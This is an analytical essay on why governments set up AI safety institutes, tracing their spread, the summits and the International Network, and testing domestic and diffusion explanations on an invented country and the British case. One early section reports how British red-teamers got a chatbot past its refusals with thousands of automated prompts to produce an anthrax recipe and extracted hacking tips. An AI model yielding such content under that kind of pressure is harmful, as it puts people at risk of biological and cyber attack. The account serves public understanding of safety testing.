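# Why countries create AI safety institutes: national motives, outside pressure and imitation

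## What AI safety institutes are and how they spread

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and supports research, standards and international cooperation on their risks. Most have no power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and more than a dozen governments have since created, designated or announced one, sometimes under another name. They focus mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

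### Inside an evaluation

The work is easiest to see at the British AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science ministry that describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. A New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express in 2026, describes four of the institute's experts trying to get anthrax instructions out of a chatbot. The chatbot declined when they simply asked, in various ways. They then ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. People in the field call such a group a red team because it plays the attacker. The group passes its findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. The same team needed about six hours to extract hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

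The anthrax exercise tests whether a model's safeguards hold, while other evaluations measure what a model can do. One of these is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The institute's researchers found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly.

Kore and Dhawan point out in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that the institutes do not aim to declare any system safe. They also relay a warning from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that a small change to an AI product can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a test of last month's version may tell you little about this month's. Companies also do not tell the British testers how their models were trained.

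### A definition, and what it leaves open

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) give the standard description of AI safety institutes in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. They studied the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they call the first wave, and found that all three were technical government bodies that focused on safety and had no regulatory powers.

The institutes are "safety-focused" in that they deal only with the risks of the most advanced models and leave the rest of AI policy to other agencies. Being part of government probably helps them negotiate access to models, and it may give them sensitive information that a private laboratory would never see. They are "technical" mostly because the people who work there are researchers, some of them well known in the field, with relatively little bureaucracy around them.

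Araujo and colleagues then name three functions. The first is research, for example the British institute's work on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a given system is safe in a given setting. The second is standards, such as the American institute's 2024 draft guidance on how developers should manage misuse of their models. The third is cooperation, which covers agreements with companies and other governments. Evaluation supports all three, since tests produce research findings, supply benchmarks that standards can build on, and give officials from different countries something specific to share.

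Araujo and colleagues count the institutes' lack of regulatory power partly as an advantage, because it spares a small new body a good deal of procedure and political trouble. The drawback, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, is that the British institute cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on goodwill. That goodwill looked uncertain in autumn 2026, when the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Britain's AI minister later confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

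A definition drawn from three closely related bodies will fit those three best. Even within the first wave, Japan said that its institute would do no research and development and planned to adopt tests from partners abroad. The European Union's AI Office tests general-purpose models and represents the EU among the institutes, but it also regulates the whole European AI market. It still counts as an equivalent body, so the "no powers" part of the definition is only generally true.

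Araujo and colleagues say that explaining why governments created these institutes is beyond their scope. But they write that the British process that led to the first AI summit heavily influenced all three first-wave institutes, which hints at an explanation.

### The summits and the International Network

That summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park. The governments present signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the British institute there. The next summits were in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, the first held in a developing country.

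Governments used the first two summits to announce institutes, and South Korea revealed its plan at the one it hosted. For the Paris summit, France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus towards innovation. Kore and Dhawan complain that safety shrank to a side event, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". In the same month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Yet Brazil used the Paris summit to announce an institute of its own, so the model still had some appeal after its first sponsors had begun to move away from the word "safety".

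The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also began in Seoul. US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched it there, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The network's short founding document was the Seoul Statement. Its signatories wanted to speed up the science of AI safety, make the institutes' work complementary and interoperable, and build a common understanding of the subject. They set no specific goals, and wrote that members "may" coordinate research, share information and develop tests together.

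The first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, brought together ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement, but in September 2024 Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed that the last place would go to Kenya. CSIS argued that the United States should want to lead the group because the safety practices it shaped would mainly affect American companies.

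The Network still exists with the same ten members, but it has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first best-practice document. It guides outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full capabilities.

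Membership in the Network is poor evidence that a country has an institute. In autumn 2024 CSIS took the inclusion of France, Kenya and Australia as a sign that more institutes were to come, which implies that these three had not yet named one. Countries can also have bodies of this kind without being members, as Germany, India and China now do.

### Who has one, and since when

Counts of AI safety institutes tend to include some that don't exist yet. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up bodies like the British one, often with British help. Their source for the number is a government release about the agreement to launch the Network, when several of the signatories had only plans. Kore and Dhawan, writing in 2025, put Germany in a "second wave" of emerging institutes alongside India, Canada, Brazil and Israel. Germany did not formally decide to establish one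 until 8 June 2026, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

Germany's institute, AISI Deutschland, began work in Berlin at the end of August 2026 with an initial core of staff from the federal network regulator and the federal cybersecurity office, according to finanzen.at's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). Days later, Wählisch (2026) noted in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the government had not yet settled the institute's mandate, its relations with other agencies, or what should happen when its researchers find a serious risk. Four cities were competing to host it.

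The American institute, by contrast, was an early leader but has declined. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, a move away from "safety" that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

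In the table, "working" means that the body has recently tested models, published something or taken up its duties. "Formed" means that a government or a 2026 report lists it as existing, which is weaker evidence that it is active. "Announced" means that there is a public plan to create it.

| Country or bloc | First step | What the government did | State in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
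| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Turned a taskforce from April 2023 into the AI Safety Institute | Working, as the AI Security Institute | Araujo and colleagues; The Indian Express |
| United States | November 2023 | Announced an institute inside NIST, its standards agency | Working, as CAISSI, but no longer publishing | Araujo and colleagues; ABC News |
| Japan | February 2024 | Created an institute within a public IT agency | Formed; Network member | Araujo and colleagues; AI Security Institute |
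| European Union | Early 2024 | Opened the AI Office, a regulator with a safety unit | Formed; Network member | Araujo and colleagues; AI Security Institute |
| Canada | April 2024 | Announced C$50 million for an institute | Working; published on evaluation in 2026 | Araujo and colleagues; AI Security Institute |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Designated its existing Digital Trust Centre | Working; published on evaluation in 2026 | Araujo and colleagues; AI Security Institute |
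| South Korea | May 2024 | Announced an institute at the Seoul summit | Formed; Network member | CSIS; AI Security Institute |
| France | May 2024 | Two national research bodies announced an evaluation programme | Working, as INESIA | CSIS; AI Security Institute |
| India | By 2025 | Joined the "second wave" | Formed | Kore and Dhawan; The Indian Express |
| Brazil | February 2025 | Announced an institute for environmental applications | Announced | Kore and Dhawan |
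| Israel | By 2025 | Joined the "second wave" | Announced | Kore and Dhawan |
| China | By 2026 | Formed a counterpart, after a loose network of research bodies in 2024 | Formed | Araujo and colleagues; The Indian Express |
| Australia | 2026 | Opened an AI security centre | Formed | The Indian Express |
| Germany | June 2026 | Decided on an institute in its National Security Council | Working since August; mandate unsettled | Wählisch; finanzen.at |
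| Malaysia | By late 2026 | Launched an institute with a national AI plan | Formed | |

Kenya is missing because only its seat in the Network can be dated with confidence. The AI Security Institute lists Kenya among the countries whose "Institutes" the Network brings together, but that is a loose description of the Network's members.

### The puzzle

Britain designed its institute mainly to examine the most powerful models before their developers release them. Few of the countries in the table have companies that build such models. When CSIS surveyed the field in 2024, almost all the companies building frontier models were American. Chinese developers have since come close. In the British institute's cyber tests, the leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Outside the United States and China, more than a dozen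 governments still have little or nothing to inspect at home. The Indian Express wrote that Britain "is not home to any major AI developers", which overlooks Google DeepMind, a London-based company with an American owner.

The other institutes can serve a practical purpose. A country that builds no frontier models will still use them, in its hospitals and banks and in its own languages, and somebody has to check how they behave there. Some of the Network's recent output fits that need. The Singaporean institute's contribution to the 2026 series was about testing whole AI systems in realistic settings, rather than the model alone, and the French institute's was about what evaluators should put first when they are short of time, computing power and access. Neither job requires a frontier developer nearby. But a government that wanted only this work could have given it to a standards office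 or a university, so it must have had some further reason to create a body on the British pattern, with a similar name and often around the time of a summit.

The institutes' reported budgets cover different periods and different jobs, so they are a poor basis for ranking countries. The British institute has about 100 staff and £360 million of government backing, according to The Indian Express, and in October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American body gets $10 million a year. ABC News puts that at about one-eighth of the British annual budget, which implies a British figure of roughly $80 million. Araujo and colleagues found C$50 million for Canada's institute, €46.5 million to set up the EU's AI Office, and $37 million for the Singaporean centre in 2022, two years before it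 became a safety institute. They could give no figure for Japan or France. Missing figures are harder to interpret. A government that publishes no budget for its institute may be funding serious work through an existing agency, or it may have mainly wanted to be able to say that it had an institute.

There are two competing kinds of explanation for why states create AI safety institutes. In domestic explanations, a state creates an institute to meet a need or interest at home, such as security, industrial growth, public trust or national standing. In external explanations, it responds to what other states, international bodies, funders or advocates do or expect. This influence can work through pressure, rivalry, evidence or imitation.

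Outside influence is easy to find. Britain has helped other governments build their institutes, and on 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the British institute's expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). However, an offer of help does not show why a government accepts it, and official statements seldom make the reason clear. When AISI Deutschland opened, for example, German officials spoke in the same announcement of resilience at home and of catching up internationally.

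## How the competing explanations can be told apart

Official statements seldom settle why a government opened an institute, so a better test is to compare what we would expect to see under each explanation. An institute created to address a problem at home should open at a different time, and spend its money on different things, than one created to please a partner or keep pace with a neighbour.

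### Reasons that begin at home

*International organizations as teachers of norms* (Finnemore, 1993) describes the usual explanation for new state bodies before offering a rival. In the usual explanation, something in a country's economic, social, political or military situation creates a need for a new bureaucracy, and domestic groups respond to that need by getting the state to change. A domestic explanation therefore requires both a problem and someone who presses for a solution. Six motives of this kind could plausibly lead a country to create an AI safety institute.

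The most obvious explanation is exposure to risk. A state with large banks, a computerised power grid or hostile neighbours has more to fear from AI-assisted hacking than a state without them. If exposure drives the decision, the most exposed states should create institutes early, and those institutes should work closely with the security services. But almost any government can describe itself as exposed, so the claim is convincing only if an attack, an intelligence assessment or similar evidence was on record before the government announced its institute.

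A government may also want access to the models. Because developers grant access voluntarily, this motive makes sense mainly for states they cannot easily ignore, and less for small ones. If access were the real aim, you would expect the institute to reach an agreement with a developer within its first year or so.

Another possible motive is public trust. Governments want hospitals, banks and public offices to use AI, and a scandal can set that back by years. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) recall in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that Australia had to cancel 400,000 welfare debts that its automated "Robodebt" scheme had wrongly issued. In the Netherlands, an algorithm pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty by mistakenly requiring them to repay child benefits, and the government resigned. After such a case, a minister might well want a public body that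 checks systems before people rely on them. But that body would mostly test applications in local use, and would have little need to test whether the newest frontier model could help someone produce anthrax.

Industrial policy is another possible explanation. Tallberg and colleagues note that states see AI as a matter of strategy and economic competition as well as risk. An institute can give local companies a place to test their products and a voice in international standards. If that is the aim, an industry ministry will probably host the institute, and companies will sit on its board.

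Ministries also have their own interests. No ministry has traditionally been responsible for AI, and whichever one hosts the institute gains staff, money and invitations to international meetings. A ministry can have this motive even without a public problem to solve, although an ambitious one can easily find a problem to cite. Outsiders rarely see this motive unless a dispute between ministries leaks or two ministries make rival proposals.

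Lastly, a leader may create an institute to show voters that their country is modern and at the front of a new technology. Launches would then cluster around elections and national AI plans, which have a domestic audience, more than around summits. But this motive is only partly domestic, since an institute impresses voters partly because admired countries already have one.

### How one government's choice reaches another

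The idea that organisations copy each other for reasons other than efficiency owes much to DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). They argued that the state and the professions had come to do more than market competition to make organisations in the same field alike. They described three processes. In the coercive process, an organisation gives way to others it depends on. In the mimetic process, it copies a model because it is unsure what to do. In the normative process, professionals with the same training and contacts bring the same ideas to every organisation that employs them.

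DiMaggio and Powell also argued that certain conditions make organisations more likely to become alike, including dependence on others for resources, vague goals, poorly understood technology and a strong profession. AI safety institutes meet nearly all of these. There is no agreed measure of a safe model, the science of evaluation is young, and many of the people who practise it know each other. Copying is therefore likely to be common in this field even if nobody applies pressure.

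The vocabulary for studying states comes from Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in their *Introduction* to a set of studies on the spread of markets and democracy. They define policy diffusion as occurring when earlier choices in other countries systematically influence a government's decision. The null hypothesis is that every government decides independently. To reject it, a researcher must show that domestic conditions alone cannot predict when governments act. Simmons and colleagues then distinguish four mechanisms of diffusion and suggest a test for each.

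Coercion means that a stronger party uses force, money or a monopoly on expertise to change what a weaker one stands to gain or lose. It can also be softer, as when a large state adopts a standard first and leaves smaller ones little choice but to follow it. To prove coercion, a researcher has to name the party applying the pressure, show that it wanted the policy, and trace the channel through which it acted. The adopters should be the states that depend most on that party. Most theorists also assume that the weaker state would otherwise have refused, which is hard to establish. Simmons and colleagues cite the political scientist James Vreeland's argument that governments often take loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want someone else to impose the conditions.

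Outside pressure to create an AI safety institute will tend to be soft, in the form of invitations, training and some money. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected the EU's AI rules to spread through four channels: other states would take them as a blueprint, the EU would promote them in international bodies, companies that already complied would make matching rules cheaper to adopt, and the EU could attach conditions to trade. The first two channels also apply to institutes, since an institute without regulatory powers can still serve as a blueprint and a sponsor can still promote it. The last two work through markets and hardly apply, because no exporter loses customers when its home country lacks an institute.

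In competition, which works between equals, a government adopts a policy because a rival has done so and may now win investment or exports at its expense. Simmons and colleagues point out that this requires the policy to affect business fairly quickly and governments to know who their rivals are. Institutes meet these conditions badly, since it is hard to picture an investor choosing between two countries because of their evaluation teams. Governments can still compete for a seat in the International Network, influence over standards or a reputation as the regional hub, but these prizes are so vague that it becomes difficult to tell competition from imitation.

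In learning, a government changes its mind because of evidence from elsewhere. Economists model this as Bayesian updating, in which the government starts with a rough estimate of how well a policy works, revises it with each foreign result, and becomes more certain when the results agree. The conclusion can still be wrong, because officials have limited time and look at a few famous successes or whatever their contacts send them. Lee and Strang, in one of the studies that Simmons and colleagues introduce, found that rich countries acted on evidence that cutting public employment helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors did. The test for learning is whether measurable success in one country raises the chance of adoption in others. The earliest followers could hardly have met this test. South Korea announced its institute in May 2024, six months after Britain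 announced its own, when there was a design to study but very few results.

A government can emulate others without evidence that the institution works. It adopts the institution because respected states have one, or because experts and international bodies have come to treat it as a normal part of a modern state. Simmons and colleagues describe how many developing countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties guaranteeing welfare rights without the means to carry them out. Ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. To detect emulation, a researcher looks at contact with the groups that promote the idea, after allowing for the other three mechanisms. Even then, contact may not be the cause. Latin American governments sent economists to train in Chicago, and those economists came home and liberalised, but the governments may have chosen Chicago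 because they already wanted liberal policies. Similarly, a government that sends an official to the British institute for three months may already want an institute of its own.

### Measuring the difference

For a long time, researchers mostly showed only that policies spread between neighbours. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) tried to measure the mechanisms separately. They followed the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each one restricted smoking in government buildings, restricted it in restaurants, or limited young people's access to cigarettes.

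They mainly distinguish learning, which concerns the action, from imitation, which concerns the actor. A child who sees someone burn a hand on a stove learns to avoid the stove, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating. They measured the opportunity to learn by the share of a state's population already living under a given smoking restriction, and imitation by whether the nearest bigger city had acted. For competition, they counted the people in cities within ten miles that had no restriction, relative to the city's own population, because restaurants feared losing smokers to those cities. For coercion, they used state laws, above all laws that barred cities from making their own rules, so coercion in this study mostly stopped cities from acting.

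In a model of imitation alone, a city was three times as likely to adopt a restriction if its nearest bigger neighbour had one. In a model with all four mechanisms, the imitation coefficient fell by more than half, and having such a neighbour made the odds of adoption about 1.6 times as high. Much of what had looked like copying was learning from cities across the state. State laws that barred local action cut the odds of adoption by 94%.

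Shipan and Volden then repeated the analysis using conditions from two years earlier. The coefficient for imitation fell again, by almost half, and was barely significant, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. The drop was steeper for imitation because a government that wants to look like its neighbour does so quickly or loses interest. They also found that larger cities learned more and imitated less, probably because they have more professional governments. A digital ministry with five specialists might likewise copy a foreign charter because it lacks the staff to write a better one.

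Shipan and Volden's method is hard to apply to AI safety institutes. It worked partly because smoking restrictions had a good record and cities seldom repealed them, so a city with the chance to learn about them would mostly have learned that they worked. The institutes have no such record yet. Shipan and Volden also had more than 30,000 observations, while here there are only a dozen or so countries to compare. With so few cases, researchers have to rely on documents, dates and budgets.

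### Science councils and central banks

Finnemore applied this reasoning to national bodies that coordinate scientific research. Few states had one in the mid-1950s, and dozens did twenty years later. If states had created them out of need, they should have done so when they acquired enough scientists, research spending or wealth to require coordination, or when they faced a military threat. She compared these conditions at the time each state acted and found no consistent threshold. States with almost no research to coordinate set up much the same kind of body as scientific powers did.

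The better explanation was the influence of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. It had come to see directing science as part of a modern state's job, and it promoted the new bodies through advisers and conferences. The parallel with AI safety institutes in countries without frontier developers is imperfect, because a country with no AI companies still uses AI, while a country with no scientists has no science to coordinate. The lack of an AI industry is therefore weaker evidence that a country doesn't need an institute.

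Polillo and Guillén (2005), in *Globalization Pressures and the State*, studied the spread of central bank independence, which many countries wrote into law during the 1990s. After controlling for domestic economic and political conditions, they found that countries that depended more on foreign trade, foreign investment and multilateral lenders gave their central banks more independence, and so did countries whose trading partners and trade rivals had done so. Lenders and investors cared about central bank independence and could punish governments that ignored them. Nobody has comparable power to make a state open an AI safety institute, so the UNESCO case is probably the closer precedent.

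### Copies that change, and copies that stay empty

A government that borrows a foreign model may rework it to fit local beliefs and practices, a process Acharya (2004) calls localisation in *How Ideas Spread*. He found that Southeast Asian governments adapted the idea of common security to the region's habit of informal consultation but resisted humanitarian intervention, which clashed with their rule against interfering in each other's affairs. Local leaders selected and adapted the ideas, and an idea was more likely to be accepted when it could strengthen something that already existed.

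Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, apply the same concept to AI governance. They count localisation among the ways developing countries can gain more room for manoeuvre, but stress that technological dependence, scarce capital and weak institutions constrain many of these countries' choices. A localised institute might keep the foreign name and the seat in the Network but spend its time on translation errors in a public health chatbot. That would show that local needs shaped the institute's work, but not that they prompted its creation, because a government can only adapt an institutional model that has already reached it.

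Other copies stay close to the original on paper but do very little. This gap between an institution's formal existence and its actual work is called decoupling. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, who study why development projects fail, use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for states that adopt the outward forms of capable government without the capability. They borrow the term from biology, where a harmless snake may have the colours of a poisonous one and get some of the same protection. Similarly, a ministry with a good organisation chart can win foreign money and approval, which weakens its incentive to improve.

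Cai and Guan argue that signing declarations is easy, and that the real test is whether a country can evaluate models, regulate what the state buys, build datasets and obtain computing power. But an idle institute does not prove that its government was only copying others. A state may accept a new norm in good faith but lack the means to act on it, as Simmons and colleagues remark about the welfare treaties. An institute may also be idle because its government created it to address a real domestic problem but has no money for it, or because it is only a few months old.

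### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the pattern each explanation would produce if it were the only cause. These patterns are deductions from the theories, and real cases will be messier.

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Design | Money and tasks | Once outside attention fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need or interest at home | After a domestic event, inquiry or budget round | Names a local problem | Suits the ministry that hosts it | Money and first projects match the problem | Work continues while the problem lasts |
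| Coercion | Soon after a stronger party's demand or offer | Repeats the sponsor's priorities | Meets the sponsor's conditions | Sponsor supplies much of the money or expertise | Work shrinks when the pressure or money ends |
| Competition | Soon after a rival's move | Mentions rank, investment or influence | Matches whatever gives the rival an edge | Enough to keep up | Lasts while the rival keeps its own |
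| Learning | After foreign results come in, so often late | Cites results, including failures | Keeps what worked and drops the rest | Goes to tasks with a good record | Changes with new evidence |
| Emulation | Close to a summit or a respected state's move | Uses the international vocabulary | Close copy, including parts of no local use | Small or unpublished budget, few tests | Work fades, though the name may remain |
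| Localisation | Later than a plain copy, after some adjustment | Joins foreign terms to local ones | Foreign frame, local additions | Goes mainly to the local additions | Work continues if local users depend on it |

Some columns deserve more weight than others. A competent official can write a paragraph to suit any explanation, but spending and staff time are harder to fake. What an institute does in its second year is probably the best single clue to what its government wanted from it.

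Whether an institute survives does not settle why it was created. Gilardi (2016) notes that researchers can study how governments abandon policies as well as how they adopt them, and the renaming of the British and American institutes in 2025 could lead other governments to lose interest. But an institute with three staff and no computers may survive because it costs almost nothing to keep, while a serious one may close in a budget crisis. An institute that began as a copy may also gain local users who later defend it, so its survival would be weak evidence of its origin. Shipan and Volden's finding that imitation is short-lived concerns how long a neighbour's example attracts new adopters, not how long the resulting policies last.

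### Three ways to get the answer wrong

It is easy to mistake a common shock for diffusion, because countries reacting to the same event can look as if they are copying each other. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, ministers everywhere saw it in the same weeks, and many would have done something about AI even if they had never heard of Bletchley Park. A rising number of adopters is not enough to distinguish the two. According to *The International Diffusion of Competition Laws*, the number of countries with competition laws grew from around 20 in 1980 to over 100 in 2006, but that increase alone would fit any of the explanations.

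Similar designs alone cannot establish that one country borrowed from another, as Das and Guha (2026) conclude in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. They compared the public lists on which governments record their own AI systems. For each pair of lists, they calculated the number of information fields found in both as a share of those found in at least one. Pairs from within two years of each other averaged 0.540 and pairs further apart averaged 0.504, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lists also had core fields in common, such as a system's name and the organisation responsible for it, which governments might have chosen independently. To establish borrowing, Das and Guha would want to see a borrowed template, technical assistance, shared professional networks or a record of how policymakers chose the design.

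If the shock of ChatGPT were the only cause, the date of each institute should depend on how exposed the country was, regardless of which countries had moved before. The institutes should also vary widely in form, because ChatGPT gave governments a reason to worry about AI but no particular reason to adopt the British pattern, including the name and the announcement at a summit. The more of those details two countries share, the less likely it is that the shock alone explains their institutes.

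Official reasons can also mislead, because officials tailor them to their audience. A minister may speak of partnership at a summit and of jobs and security in parliament. A government that copied another has an incentive to describe a national need, while one that acted for its own reasons may stress its foreign partners to gain credibility. Statements are most useful when they go against the speaker's interest or were made before there was a decision to defend. A tender, job advertisement or early budget request often reveals more than the launch speech.

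A study of only the countries that created institutes leaves out those that faced the same conditions and did not. Suppose that Britain offered help to thirty countries, and that ten created institutes while twenty did not. A study of the ten would show that they all received an offer, but not that most countries with an offer created no institute. Explaining why only some did would require comparing the ten with the twenty. Judging whether the offer helped at all would also require knowing how many countries created institutes without one. Shipan and Volden avoided this problem by including all 675 cities, whether or not they ever restricted smoking. A study of AI safety institutes therefore needs to include countries that don't have one.

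### An invented country

Tarenia is an imaginary country with 30 million people, large banks and no frontier developer. In March, criminals use cloned voices to empty several thousand bank accounts. In June, a parliamentary committee recommends that a public body test AI systems. A neighbouring rival announces an AI safety institute in September. In October, Britain offers Tarenia training and $1 million. In November, Tarenia's digital minister goes to an international summit and announces an institute with 12 staff and $3 million for its first year.

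The November date does almost nothing to distinguish emulation from domestic motives, because governments like to save good news for summits whatever their motive. Suppose 80% of governments that emulate would announce at a summit, and 60% of governments with purely domestic reasons would too. Someone who began with even odds between the two explanations would multiply them by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, and end up 57% confident in emulation. The June report is much better evidence because it came before the rival's move and the British offer, so Tarenia's interest in testing did not begin with either. But the committee asked only for "some public body", and a unit inside the bank regulator would have met that request.

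Britain does not appear to have coerced Tarenia. There was no threat, and nothing suggests that Tarenia would have refused to create the institute without Britain's involvement. Britain did want the institute, had a channel for influence, and funded a third of the first budget. If the files showed that the digital ministry had asked Britain to make the offer to help it win an argument with the finance ministry, the foreign money would look more like a tool in a domestic dispute.

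The rival's announcement fits competition and emulation equally well. Tarenia's government may have feared losing a seat in the Network, or it may have felt that a country of its rank ought to have an institute. A cabinet paper estimating what the country would lose by falling behind would be evidence for competition. If no such paper exists, the tests cannot distinguish the two explanations, and it is better to leave the question open.

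Learning explains the Tarenian case poorly. Tarenian officials spent three days in London, and their memo describes the British organisation chart but doesn't discuss whether the tests had made any model safer. The founding decree then gives the institute the job of examining frontier models before release, although no developer has agreed to this and the institute has no computers for it. That clause looks like a plain copy. During its first year, however, the institute tests voice checks and chatbots for Tarenian banks in the country's two main languages. This work is decoupled from the decree, but it is what the committee wanted in response to the March fraud.

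Two years later the British funding ends and the Tarenian government replaces it. This is evidence that the government has a domestic reason to keep the institute. It is weaker evidence about why the government created the institute, because by then the banks have come to like the free testing.

### One cause for the decision, another for the form

Domestic and external explanations compete only when they answer the same question. Part of the difficulty with Tarenia comes from treating three questions as one: why the state acted at all, why it acted that autumn, and why it chose an AI safety institute over a unit in the bank regulator. The fraud and the committee explain reasonably well why it acted. The summit, the rival and the British offer may explain the date, and the British model explains the institute's name and much of the decree.

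Studies of other policies also tend to find several causes. Elkins, Guzman and Simmons, as summarised by Simmons and colleagues, found that developing countries mostly signed treaties to protect foreign investors after their main economic rivals had signed. Countries drawing on IMF money were also more likely to sign, which may reflect some pressure. The study found signs of learning too, since more countries signed in years when the treaties were associated with higher investment. It found no evidence of emulation, because shared language, region and colonial history made no difference.

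Saying that both explanations are true can be a way to avoid deciding between them, so each needs its own test. If Tarenia would probably have set up some other testing body at about the same time even if Britain had never built an institute, the need at home explains the decision and the foreign example explains the form. If the minister would have announced the same institute at the same summit even without the fraud, outside influence explains the decision as well as the form.

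The roles can also be reversed. A government may create an institute because a summit is coming and its partners expect an announcement, then leave the details to officials who focus it on local hospitals and languages. From the outside, that institute and Tarenia's would look almost identical, since both would have British-style names and test bank or hospital software. Telling them apart depends on the order of events inside the government, particularly whether anyone was asking for such a body before the invitation came.

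## The United Kingdom: the first institute and its promotion abroad

When Britain launched its institute, no other country had a working one to copy. The United States had announced its own by then, and the British government named it as a partner on launch day, but British officials had already spent months building a team. The decision must therefore have rested mainly on domestic reasons. Those reasons are harder to identify, because ministers described the project quite differently in April 2023 and in November.

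### From building models to testing them

In April 2023 the UK government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are AI systems trained on large amounts of data for many uses, like those behind ChatGPT. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gives the taskforce responsibility for accelerating British capability in these models. Ministers wanted "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption", according to IET's *Government invests £100m in next generation AI taskforce*. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes a plan for British models that would rival ChatGPT and help make the country a "science and technology superpower by 2030". Trials in public services were due within six months.

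The plan included safety as a way to reach these goals, which gave the public-trust motive an industrial purpose. insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) includes the government's argument that safety and reliability were the greatest capability Britain could develop, because they would give the public and businesses the confidence to adopt AI.

IET reported that ministers modelled the taskforce on an earlier British one, the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce, which had bought vaccines quickly under a chair from outside government. The new taskforce also got an outside chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak still spoke of leadership in "AI safety and development", while Hogarth linked his job to the coming summit on AI safety.

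The taskforce then became the Frontier AI Taskforce and spent four months building what ministers called the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate frontier risks. On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute and kept Hogarth as chair. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its first task was to prepare to test the powerful models that developers were expected to release the following year. The project's purpose had shifted in little more than six months from building and adopting British AI to testing AI developed by others.

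### Fear, access and the wish to lead

The Indian Express traces the institute to a meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security, and that the pace had surprised even them. The meeting took place in May 2023, a month after the government had announced the taskforce, so it can't explain the taskforce's original £100 million, though it may explain the turn towards frontier risks. Sunak was also defending his own creation when he told the story, and the three executives had commercial reasons to impress a prime minister with the power of their products.

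The institute's later work is better evidence that the fear was real. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it works with the national security agencies on emerging threats. Its staff come from the intelligence services, universities and technology companies. It keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies. A government that wanted only prestige would have little reason to fund research it kept private.

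Hogarth's own conduct supports the same conclusion, though it is better evidence of his motives than of the cabinet's. He had been an early backer of Anthropic, and after joining he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it seemed it might soon be worth $900 billion.

The UK government planned from the first day for the institute to have access to companies' models. It announced at the launch that leading AI companies had agreed to partner with the institute. It wanted to test new models before release, so that developers would not be "marking their own homework". In return, Britain could offer a skilled team to find weaknesses in the companies' models, and it gave that team priority use of a new national supercomputing network. The approach worked for some time. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos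 model from the public because of its hacking abilities, and the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

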